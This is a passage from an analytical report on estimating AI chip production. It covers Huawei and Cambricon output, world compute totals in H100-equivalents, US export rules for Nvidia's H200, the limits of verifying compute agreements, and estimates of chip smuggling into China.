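(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would support 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses. This assumes Huawei got 80 percent of the imported stacks. The remainder would support 410,000 if Huawei got 90 percent, and 150,000 if it got 70 percent.

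Epoch AI then raises its estimate from 280,000 to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved some of its stock. The evidence is that monthly revenue rose sharply at two distributors of Samsung memory. Epoch AI treats revenue above the distributors' usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by $15 per gigabyte to estimate the amount of memory. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

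### When memory replaces logic as the limit

Patel and colleagues think memory was already limiting Ascend production in 2025. They estimate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year with enough memory for every available die, compared with the 805,000 it was on course to make. For 2026, they estimate that it could make more than 5 million 910Cs with enough memory, but about 300,000 without imports.

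The 300,000 figure depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Those chips need 500,000 dies, which SMIC could make from about 3,000 wafers a month even at a yield of 18 percent. That is 5 percent of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for in 2026. Logic dies would limit production again only if SMIC's yield or Ascend's share of its wafers were much lower than this.

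Bloomberg's sources gave more weight to logic and packaging. According to Gulf News, they said SMIC's yields were underwhelming and that the difficulty of joining two dies in one package partly explained the shortage of 910Cs.

Huawei has since found a way around part of the memory limit. Its new Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR, which was in mass production early in 2026, probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type than HBM that CXMT already makes in quantity. It is meant for the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's input and memory speed matters less. The 950DT has faster memory and was due to follow late in the year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support:

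| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stock of imported HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's figure is five times SemiAnalysis's forecast, although their estimates for Chinese HBM are close. SemiAnalysis estimates that it is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. The difference comes from the 950PR, which SemiAnalysis did not anticipate, and from imported memory that SemiAnalysis expected to have run out.

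The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's total. The match is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 950PRs also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei misses its 950PR target by a third, the total falls to 1.25 million.

Timing assumptions have an even larger effect on the 240,000 figure. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. If growth were steady, CXMT would start about 86,000 wafers between January and July 2026, and at most 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's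 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

The 950 also needs less of SMIC's capacity than the 910C. Its two logic dies measure about 400 mm² each, and about 137 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At the defect density in the phone-processor example, 35 percent of them would work, or 48 per wafer, compared with about 14 for the 910C. The 950 uses a newer version of SMIC's process, so the real yield could be quite different. At a 35 percent yield, all the 950s in the table would take about 4,600 wafers a month, or 8 percent of SMIC's 2026 capacity.

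Other forecasts for 2026 fall between 300,000 and 1.5 million:

- Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a successor with four dies. Together these use exactly the 1.6 million dies they gave as the target for the year. Dies would rise by 60 percent from 2025, while the number of packages stayed at about 700,000.
- Notebookcheck gives about a million 910Cs, limited by both memory and dies.
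- DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors, with Huawei taking more than half, or at least 1.06 million. The forecast is for growth of 136 percent, which implies only 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million for the same year, so DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition.

SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 and CXMT's HBM wafers to reach 55,000. Epoch AI's method can turn these forecasts into a rough unit count. With the same five-month lag, chips finished in 2027 would draw on about 385,000 HBM wafers, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75 to 70 percent. Huawei would then have 3.2 to 4.2 times as much Chinese HBM as in 2026, enough for about 800,000 to 1 million 950DTs with 96 GB each, or 520,000 to 670,000 with 144 GB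 each. Better memory yields would raise these numbers. Memory would still be the limit, because SMIC could make a million 950DTs with about 5 percent of its 2027 capacity.

### Cambricon's published count

Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer that also depends on SMIC, shows how much easier the problem becomes when a company publishes a count. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. But these totals cover all its products, including small chips for devices outside data centers, which the company calls edge chips. Epoch AI isolates the main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, in four steps:

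1. Production rose 409.84 percent in 2025, so Cambricon made about 25,000 units in 2024. Sales rose 201.57 percent, so it sold about 38,900.
2. Other analysts put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. Epoch AI therefore treats 25,000 of the units sold as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,900 as edge chips.
3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 470 yuan each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price means about 7,200 chips.
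4. Subtracting these from total sales leaves 117,436 − 7,200 ≈ 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is the weakest, because the 25,000 units produced could include edge chips, but this makes little difference to the result. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI calculates, Cambricon sold 14,400 of them in 2025 and about 103,000 Siyuan 590s, only 7 percent fewer 590s than with Epoch AI's cost figure.

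The count also provides a small test of other methods. Cambricon's data center products brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, and press reports that September put the Siyuan 590's market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing that revenue by the price gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, which is 2 to 27 percent too low, probably because large customers paid less than the market price. Goldman Sachs had forecast that Cambricon would make 142,000 chips in 2025, according to 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. That was 11 percent more than Cambricon produced and 29 percent more than the number of Siyuan 590s it sold.

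IDC's figure for Cambricon was about 116,000, within 5 percent of Epoch AI's. This agreement slightly supports IDC's Huawei figure, but IDC may have had Cambricon's own data to work from, and Huawei provides nothing comparable.

Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI lists all of these under the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, although the Bloomberg report it cites forecasts at most 300,000 of those two models. Any increase in Cambricon's production would compete with Ascend for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory.

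### How far Huawei can expand, and who cites which estimate

SemiAnalysis sees few limits on Huawei's production apart from memory. In the ChinaTalk interview, Patel said that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even with a 20 percent yield, because it can still buy advanced equipment. Patel and colleagues consider the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips far too low. But they also conclude that export controls are working, because a shortage of HBM prevents Huawei from finishing most of the chips SMIC could make. They want tighter controls on CXMT and on the Chinese companies that stack and package its memory.

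Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind even as memory becomes easier to get. It estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output of computing power would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. The weaker performance of each chip would matter more by then than it does now. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, which assumes 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 percent as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI attributes much of this gap to export controls.

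American officials have used both low and high estimates in debates over export controls. Kessler gave his figure of 200,000 in reply to lawmakers who worried that China was catching up, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), though he added that the number was no reason for "a false sense of security". Six months later, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that estimates of Huawei's production capacity had figured in the government's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. On that reasoning, the United States gains less by withholding its own chips if Huawei can make more Ascends.

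In June 2026, Feith (2026) cited another low estimate in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of US production. This estimate measures computing power rather than the number of Huawei chips. On paper a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950, so the estimate corresponds to between 420,000 and 1.1 million 950s. The top of that range is still below Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million Ascends, although that total includes 910Cs, which makes the comparison inexact.

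## The world total: adding the estimates into a stock of compute

A B300 is about 17 times as fast as an H20, so a world total that simply counted chips would say little about computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of the counts in the earlier sections, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents before adding:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)*

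A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers because developers widely use that format to run models and the major labs also train with it. Another format would usually give similar ratios between chips, since halving the length of the numbers tends to double a chip's peak speed.

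These ratios follow from the table of sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| B200 and B300 | 2.53 |
| TPU v7 | 2.33 |
| MI300X | 1.32 |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 |
| A100 | 0.32 |
| TPU v5e | 0.20 |
| H20 | 0.15 |

### From 15 million to 20 million

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later documentation gives about 20 million, including over 10 million sold in 2025. Much of the difference comes from the last quarter of 2025, which the January data covered only in part. Nvidia's figures ended on 26 October and Google's on 2 November.

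The later total can be roughly rebuilt. The January table adds up to 16.5 million through September 2025, and the revised Trainium2 count lowers that by about 0.6 million. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that appears to use Epoch AI's data, has figures for the full fourth quarter.

| Designer | Through September 2025 | October to December 2025 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 3.0 million | 13.6 million | 66% |
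| Google | 2.8 million | 1.0 million | 3.8 million | 18% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 0.2 million | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 0.9 million | 0.2 million | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.6 million | 0.1 million | 0.7 million | 3% |
| Total | 16.0 million | 4.5 million | 20.5 million | |

By year, the same figures give 0.3 million for 2022, 1.3 million for 2023, 5.2 million for 2024 and 13.7 million for 2025. Two-thirds of the computing power sold in those four years was sold in 2025.

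Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and finds growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The 90 percent interval, 2.7 to 4.1, reflects the scatter of the quarterly figures around the trend line but not the uncertainty in each chip count. Leaving out that uncertainty matters less for the growth rate than it would for the total, because an error that inflated every quarter by the same percentage would not change the growth rate.

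An October 2026 estimate from Epoch AI puts growth below 3.3 times a year. It finds that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in volume. A forecaster should probably use the newer rate, which multiplies sales by about 6 over two years, compared with 11 at the older rate.

Some of the early growth also comes from changes in coverage. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so their earlier sales are missing. Sales in 2024 were 4.0 times those of 2023 for all five designers combined, but 3.1 times for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch AI expects little effect on its long-run trend because it puts the other designers at under 10 percent of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for more than a fifth of that quarter's computing power, even after the Trainium2 correction.

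The estimate of 20 million is for the end of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, they added another 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, for a total of about 42 million. If they grew only 2 times a year, the total would be about 40 million. These totals are extrapolations, but one newer estimate is consistent with them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents. That would be 22 percent of the 9 million extrapolated for the quarter, the same share Google had at the end of 2025. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter, to roughly 800,000, and their total computing power doubled because a larger share of them were newer chips.

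### What peak arithmetic ignores

Peak speed measures how fast a chip can calculate when its data is already at hand, which it often isn't. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory repeatedly. When it serves few users at once, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, limits how fast it generates text.

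The H100 and the H20 change places when bandwidth is the measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives the H100's bandwidth as about 3.3 terabytes per second, and Nvidia specifies 4.0 for the H20. Suppose a model's weights take up 66 gigabytes, which fits in either chip's memory. Reading them once takes:

H100: 66 GB ÷ 3,300 GB per second = 20 milliseconds

H20: 66 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 16.5 milliseconds

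The H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at a job limited by memory bandwidth, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. On a job limited by arithmetic, such as most training, the H100 would be nearly seven times as fast. The January table converts chips by arithmetic speed, so its 1.5 million H20s count as 0.22 million H100-equivalents, but by bandwidth they would count as 1.8 million.

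The unit also counts the H200 as equal to the H100, despite its 76 percent larger memory, and doesn't count the B300's extra memory over the B200. Google's v6e has twice the peak speed of its v5p, but Epoch AI thinks the v5p may still suit some work better because it has much more memory.

For the world as a whole, the two measures give similar totals. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of 21 million H100s. Its 90 percent interval is 68 million to 75 million terabytes per second when it varies its assumption about which version of each chip sold most. The totals agree partly by luck, because chips with relatively fast memory offset chips with relatively fast arithmetic. The unit may still be unreliable for one country or company, whose mix of chips can be very different.

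Networking matters too, because large models run across many chips that constantly exchange data. Two groups with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ greatly in useful output if one has slower links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An analyst who used H100-equivalents to forecast how many agents the world could run would have underestimated that year's growth.

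### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI counts delivered chips, so its total is larger than the installed stock, which is the chips in use. The total also includes new chips that aren't running yet and old ones that have stopped working.

When sales grow quickly, even a short delay between sale and use means that many of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and late that year it said the delay had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker buys the chip, well before a cloud company receives it, so the full delay from sale to use may be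 longer than CoreWeave's figures.

Chips also sit unused if a data center has no electricity for them. If none of the fourth quarter's chips were running at the end of 2025, and 25% of the third quarter's 3.7 million H100-equivalents still lacked power, the installed stock would be about 15 million. The total already excludes chips that Nvidia has not sold, such as the H200s in its warehouses.

Retirement has had much less effect so far. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years and doesn't subtract retired chips. If sales grow by a factor of *g* every year and every chip lasts exactly *L* years, the share of all chips ever sold that still work is:

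*share still working = 1 − 1 ÷ g^L*

| Annual growth in sales | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 97% | 99.9% |
| 2.5 times | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1.5 times | 70% | 91% |
| 1.2 times | 42% | 67% |

At recent growth rates, doubling the assumed chip life changes the stock by only 3 to 6 percent. Actual sales figures show an even smaller effect on the stock at the end of 2025. A three-year life removes the 0.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022, a little over 1 percent of the total, and a six-year life removes none.

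The assumed lifespan would matter far more if growth stopped. If sales stayed at their 2025 level, the cumulative total would reach about 62 million at the end of 2028. A three-year lifespan would leave 41 million of that in use, and a six-year lifespan would leave about 61 million.

A shortage of power could also lead companies to retire chips sooner. An A100 uses about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent and a B300 about 550, based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's table. A company that can't get more electricity could therefore more than double its computing capacity by replacing working A100s with B300s.

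### Chips outside the total

Epoch AI leaves out several designers of AI chips and estimates that together they probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's computing power. On a base of 20.5 million, that would be at most 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The available figures suggest a smaller number:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If there were 500,000, each a quarter as fast as an H100, they would add 0.13 million.
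- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100. It probably missed that target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of the year. Even the full 250,000 would add only 0.25 million.
- Groq, a start-up whose business Nvidia has largely taken over, expected $500 million of revenue in 2025. At the B300's price per H100-equivalent, about $17,000, that would buy 29,000 H100-equivalents.
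- IDC's count of 1.65 million Chinese accelerators in 2025 leaves about 720,000 after subtracting its figures for Huawei and Cambricon. If the rest were as fast as Huawei's 910B, they would add about 0.25 million.

These come to roughly 0.65 million, or 3 percent of the total. Microsoft's Maia chips and those of the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova would add to that, but there is little public information about how many exist.

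The 10 percent limit doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, which Epoch AI excludes separately, though some people use them for small AI projects. Close to 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data centers, so its gaming cards, professional cards and car chips together are a much smaller business. Including consumer cards would also make the total less useful for studying large AI systems, because most of them never run AI models at scale.

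### Checks against power, parts and known sites

In the January release, Epoch AI says that the chips in the database would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Epoch AI calculates this figure by multiplying each chip count by the chip's maximum sustained power, so it can't serve as an independent check on the total. If the counts were 20 percent too high, the power figure would be too. A whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone, so the sites would need over 20 gigawatts if every chip were running.

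A company's own figure for its power capacity provides independent evidence, because converting it into a number of chips doesn't require Nvidia's revenue or chip prices. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it used had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If a site draws twice its chips' rated power, that is enough for 1.36 million H100s, or for B300s equivalent to 1.71 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The result of the power calculation depends on the assumed mix of chips.

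The same source estimates 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, partly from power figures and studies of their data centers. Together the three companies used about 3.5 million. The world total has to be larger than that, but the estimate is almost six times as large, so the comparison is a weak test of the estimate.

Memory and packaging set a tighter limit in the opposite direction. The estimate assigns 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so the true number of their chips can be at most about 11 percent higher. It could be lower if more of the memory went to stock or other buyers. This check is independent because the supply figures for memory and packaging don't depend on Nvidia's or Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI's totals for spending on components, however, depend on that revenue, because Epoch AI calculates them by multiplying the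 cost of each chip's parts by the estimated number of chips.

Surveys of individual data centers provide another lower limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that in September 2026 its survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. For some sites, the evidence is satellite images and statements from the owners. The 44 percent figure is less independent than that evidence, because Epoch AI has to divide by a world total, presumably its own. If the true total were a quarter higher, the same sites would account for 35 percent.

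*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, has the same limitation. They estimate that their dataset contains 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity by comparing it with public estimates of chip production and sales. This share shows how incomplete the dataset is if the sales estimates are right, but it can't confirm those estimates. The supercomputers in the dataset are evidence that the world has at least their combined computing power. Pilz and colleagues also find that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, the same pace as Epoch AI's newer estimate for quarterly sales. But the two rates measure different things and could easily diverge if companies built more medium-sized sites.

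Customs records may eventually provide a better check on the world total. Epoch AI has used them, together with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those figures are shares of the total, so they can't be used to check its size.

### How errors in the vendor estimates combine

Errors in the vendor estimates partly cancel if they are independent and add up if they have the same cause. To see the difference, assume the following errors, which are loosely based on Epoch AI's ranges for single chips and quarters:

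| Designer | H100-equivalents | Assumed error | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 million | 15% | 2.04 million |
| Google | 3.8 million | 25% | 0.95 million |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 25% | 0.30 million |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 20% | 0.22 million |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 30% | 0.21 million |

If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the errors would add up to 3.7 million, or 18 percent of the total. If the errors were independent, they would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2.3 million, or 11 percent. Nvidia's estimate accounts for most of the error in both cases, and an error of 2.0 million would remain even if the other four estimates were perfect.

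Huang's October 2025 figures suggest that the real error in the Nvidia estimate is smaller. His 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells equal 11.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with 10.7 million in Epoch AI's model. The difference is 7 percent, compared with 2 percent when counting packages. A 7 percent error across all of Nvidia's chips would be about 0.95 million H100-equivalents, no more than the error for Google. A published TPU count would then improve the world total about as much as another count from Nvidia.

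Large errors in the estimates for smaller vendors don't change the world total much. If Huawei had made only 200,000 Ascends in 2025, all of them 910Cs, the total would fall by less than 2 percent. An error of that size would still matter a great deal in a comparison of China with the United States.

The estimates aren't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis supplies evidence on Nvidia's prices, Amazon's production growth and Huawei's output. A mistake in its general approach could affect all three. But Nvidia and Broadcom report their own revenues, and their chips make up more than four-fifths of the total.

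A much quicker way to estimate the world total is to divide one Nvidia sales figure by an assumed market share. Nvidia has 63 percent of the computing power in the January table, and dividing Huang's 11.6 million by that share gives 18.4 million. This is close to the table's total of 18.1 million, but the agreement is weak evidence because the share comes from the same table.

An assumed share of 80 percent would give only 14.5 million. The total also depends on whether the share is measured in chips, revenue or computing power. Using Nvidia's share of chips, which was 46 percent in the January table, would give 25 million. Using its share of revenue would make the total too low, because Nvidia charges more for the same computing power. At Epoch AI's midpoint prices, a B200 costs about $14,700 per H100-equivalent and a TPU v6e about $4,400.

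The shortcut also carries any error in Nvidia's figure into the estimates for every other company. A 10 percent error in Nvidia's count changes the world total by 10 percent with the shortcut, but by less than 7 percent when an analyst adds separate estimates. Mistaking Huang's 6 million Blackwell dies for packages would add 7.6 million H100-equivalents to Nvidia's total and, with the shortcut, 12 million to the world total.

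## What the estimates can support: export rules, verification and forecasts

The accuracy an accelerator count needs depends on its use. An error of 15 percent barely changes a forecast for 2030, but it makes a count useless for finding a hidden data center. Export rules require some numbers that the seller knows exactly and others that nobody can observe.

### The H200 rule

Until January 2026 the US Commerce Department presumed it would deny any license to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

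The policy covers chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. Blackwell is 2.53 times as fast and has a TPP of about 40,000, so BIS still presumes denial of export licenses for it.

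To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to certify, among other things, that:

- the exports will not delay any US customer's order for the seller's advanced chips;
- production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users;
- exports to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of US shipments of the same product;
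- an independent US laboratory will check every shipment, at least by sampling.

The introduction to the rule states the 50 percent cap in units, but the binding text states it in TPP and counts everything since the product first shipped to US customers. The two versions give the same limit for a single chip model, but they could differ if BIS pooled several models in one application. Suppose US customers had received 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and another 100,000 with a TPP of 8,000. A cap in units would allow 100,000 exports, all of which could be the faster chip, while a cap in TPP would allow only 75,000 of the faster chip.

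| Condition | What BIS needs to know | What outsiders can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Speed and memory bandwidth | Both, from published specifications |
| 50 percent cap | All US and Chinese shipments of the model | Shipments of all Hoppers, but not of H200s alone |
| No delayed US orders | Nvidia's order book and usual lead times | Very little |
| No diverted capacity | What the capacity would have made otherwise | Wafers and memory that the exports used |

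Nvidia must report its US unit count to BIS, so BIS can apply the cap without an outside estimate. Outsiders can only check whether the reported numbers are plausible, because Epoch AI's sales data combine the H200 with the H100. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If these count as exports to China, the cap requires at least 1.2 million US shipments.

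Huang put Hopper shipments outside China at 4 million, and Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States. If Hoppers followed that pattern, US customers received about 2.9 million, and 42 percent of those would have to be H200s, which is plausible. But if the H200's share was only 30 percent, the cap would be about 430,000, and we can't tell from public data which share is right.

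### Whether exports take capacity from US customers

The capacity condition is harder to test because it depends on what TSMC and Nvidia would have made without the exports. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists testing this condition as one use for its data, which are estimates of wafers, packaging and memory derived from chip counts.

The conversion gives an upper limit on what US customers could lose. At 32 good Hoppers per CoWoS wafer, 100,000 H200s take about 3,100 wafers, enough for 44,000 to 50,000 Blackwells. The H200s' memory, at 141 GB each, would be enough for about 49,000 B300s at 288 GB each. Since a Blackwell is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, 100,000 H200s could displace 110,000 to 127,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more computing power than the H200s provide.

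The actual loss could be much smaller, because TSMC would have to convert the packaging lines from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L before they could produce Blackwells, and H200s already in stock take no new capacity. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. But it restarted H200 production for Chinese orders in March 2026, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), and the chips in Hong Kong could come from that stock or from new production.

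Whether an export passes also depends on how BIS interprets "foundry capacity". In 2025 the four largest designers used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers, but most of the CoWoS packaging and HBM. If BIS considers only logic wafers, almost any export would pass, even when packaging is so scarce that making each H200 delays a Blackwell. Memory makers aren't foundries, so an HBM shortage would matter only under the condition about delayed orders.

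Epoch AI's data can't show whether capacity was idle. The unattributed supply includes other companies' purchases, and Epoch AI recommends treating it as a rough indication. The data also end in December 2025, before the rule took effect. Published figures for TSMC's 2026 capacity differ by nearly a quarter, while 100,000 H200s would use about 0.25 percent of that capacity. Outsiders can therefore estimate how large the effect could be, but they can't determine whether Nvidia met the condition.

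### Sales under the policy

Nvidia received its first license in February 2026, for small amounts and with a 25 percent duty, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports a limit of 75,000 chips, which may apply to each company or to all ten combined.

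In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. At 2025 prices of $22,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the revenue covers all licensed Hopper products, so this range isn't a count of H200s alone.

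The licensing policy remains in place after Nvidia's decision, but Congress may tighten it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act, which had not yet become law, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

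A newer BIS rule, issued in November 2026, requires much finer data. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Estimates of Nvidia's sales can't show who rents 750 chips, so the rule depends on customer records. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers come from restricted countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

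### Why a world total cannot reveal a hidden cluster

Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing power a country or company can use for AI. To check whether anyone was hiding chips, inspectors could estimate how many chips exist, subtract the number their owners have declared and investigate the difference.

That difference would be too uncertain to reveal even a very large cluster. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the estimate is accurate to within 10 percent, error alone could produce a gap of 2 million. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center in February 2025 had 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1 percent of that total.

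| Amount to detect | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold in the BIS rule | 750 | 0.004% |
| Data center drawing 1 megawatt | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Largest data center in February 2025 | 200,000 | 1% |
| 10 percent error in the total | 2 million | 10% |

Chips in transit or awaiting installation would widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If owners declared only running chips, 4 million to 8 million would appear to be missing even if nobody had hidden any. Subtracting the chips in known data centers wouldn't solve this, because Epoch AI's survey covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

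Inspectors at TSMC could count packages directly, but a false yield report could still hide some. If a line starts a million Blackwells and 95 percent of them work, reporting 90 percent would conceal 50,000 accelerators, or about 126,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to count the scrapped packages too.

Estimates of world production are more useful for verifying coarse limits. If an agreement required every company to halve production, an estimate with a 15 percent error could show whether the industry as a whole had roughly complied, but not that every company had.

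### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The error in the world total, 11 to 18 percent by the earlier calculation, is 2.3 million to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, larger than even the upper end of the smuggling estimate. Better production estimates still wouldn't reveal the smuggled chips, because Nvidia had already sold them and the total already includes them.

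One of Epoch AI's two estimates of chip smuggling starts with cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Many of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may not have reached China.

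The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. Suppose 80 percent of the alleged amount is real. The total would then be:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 = 282,000

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 2.3 million

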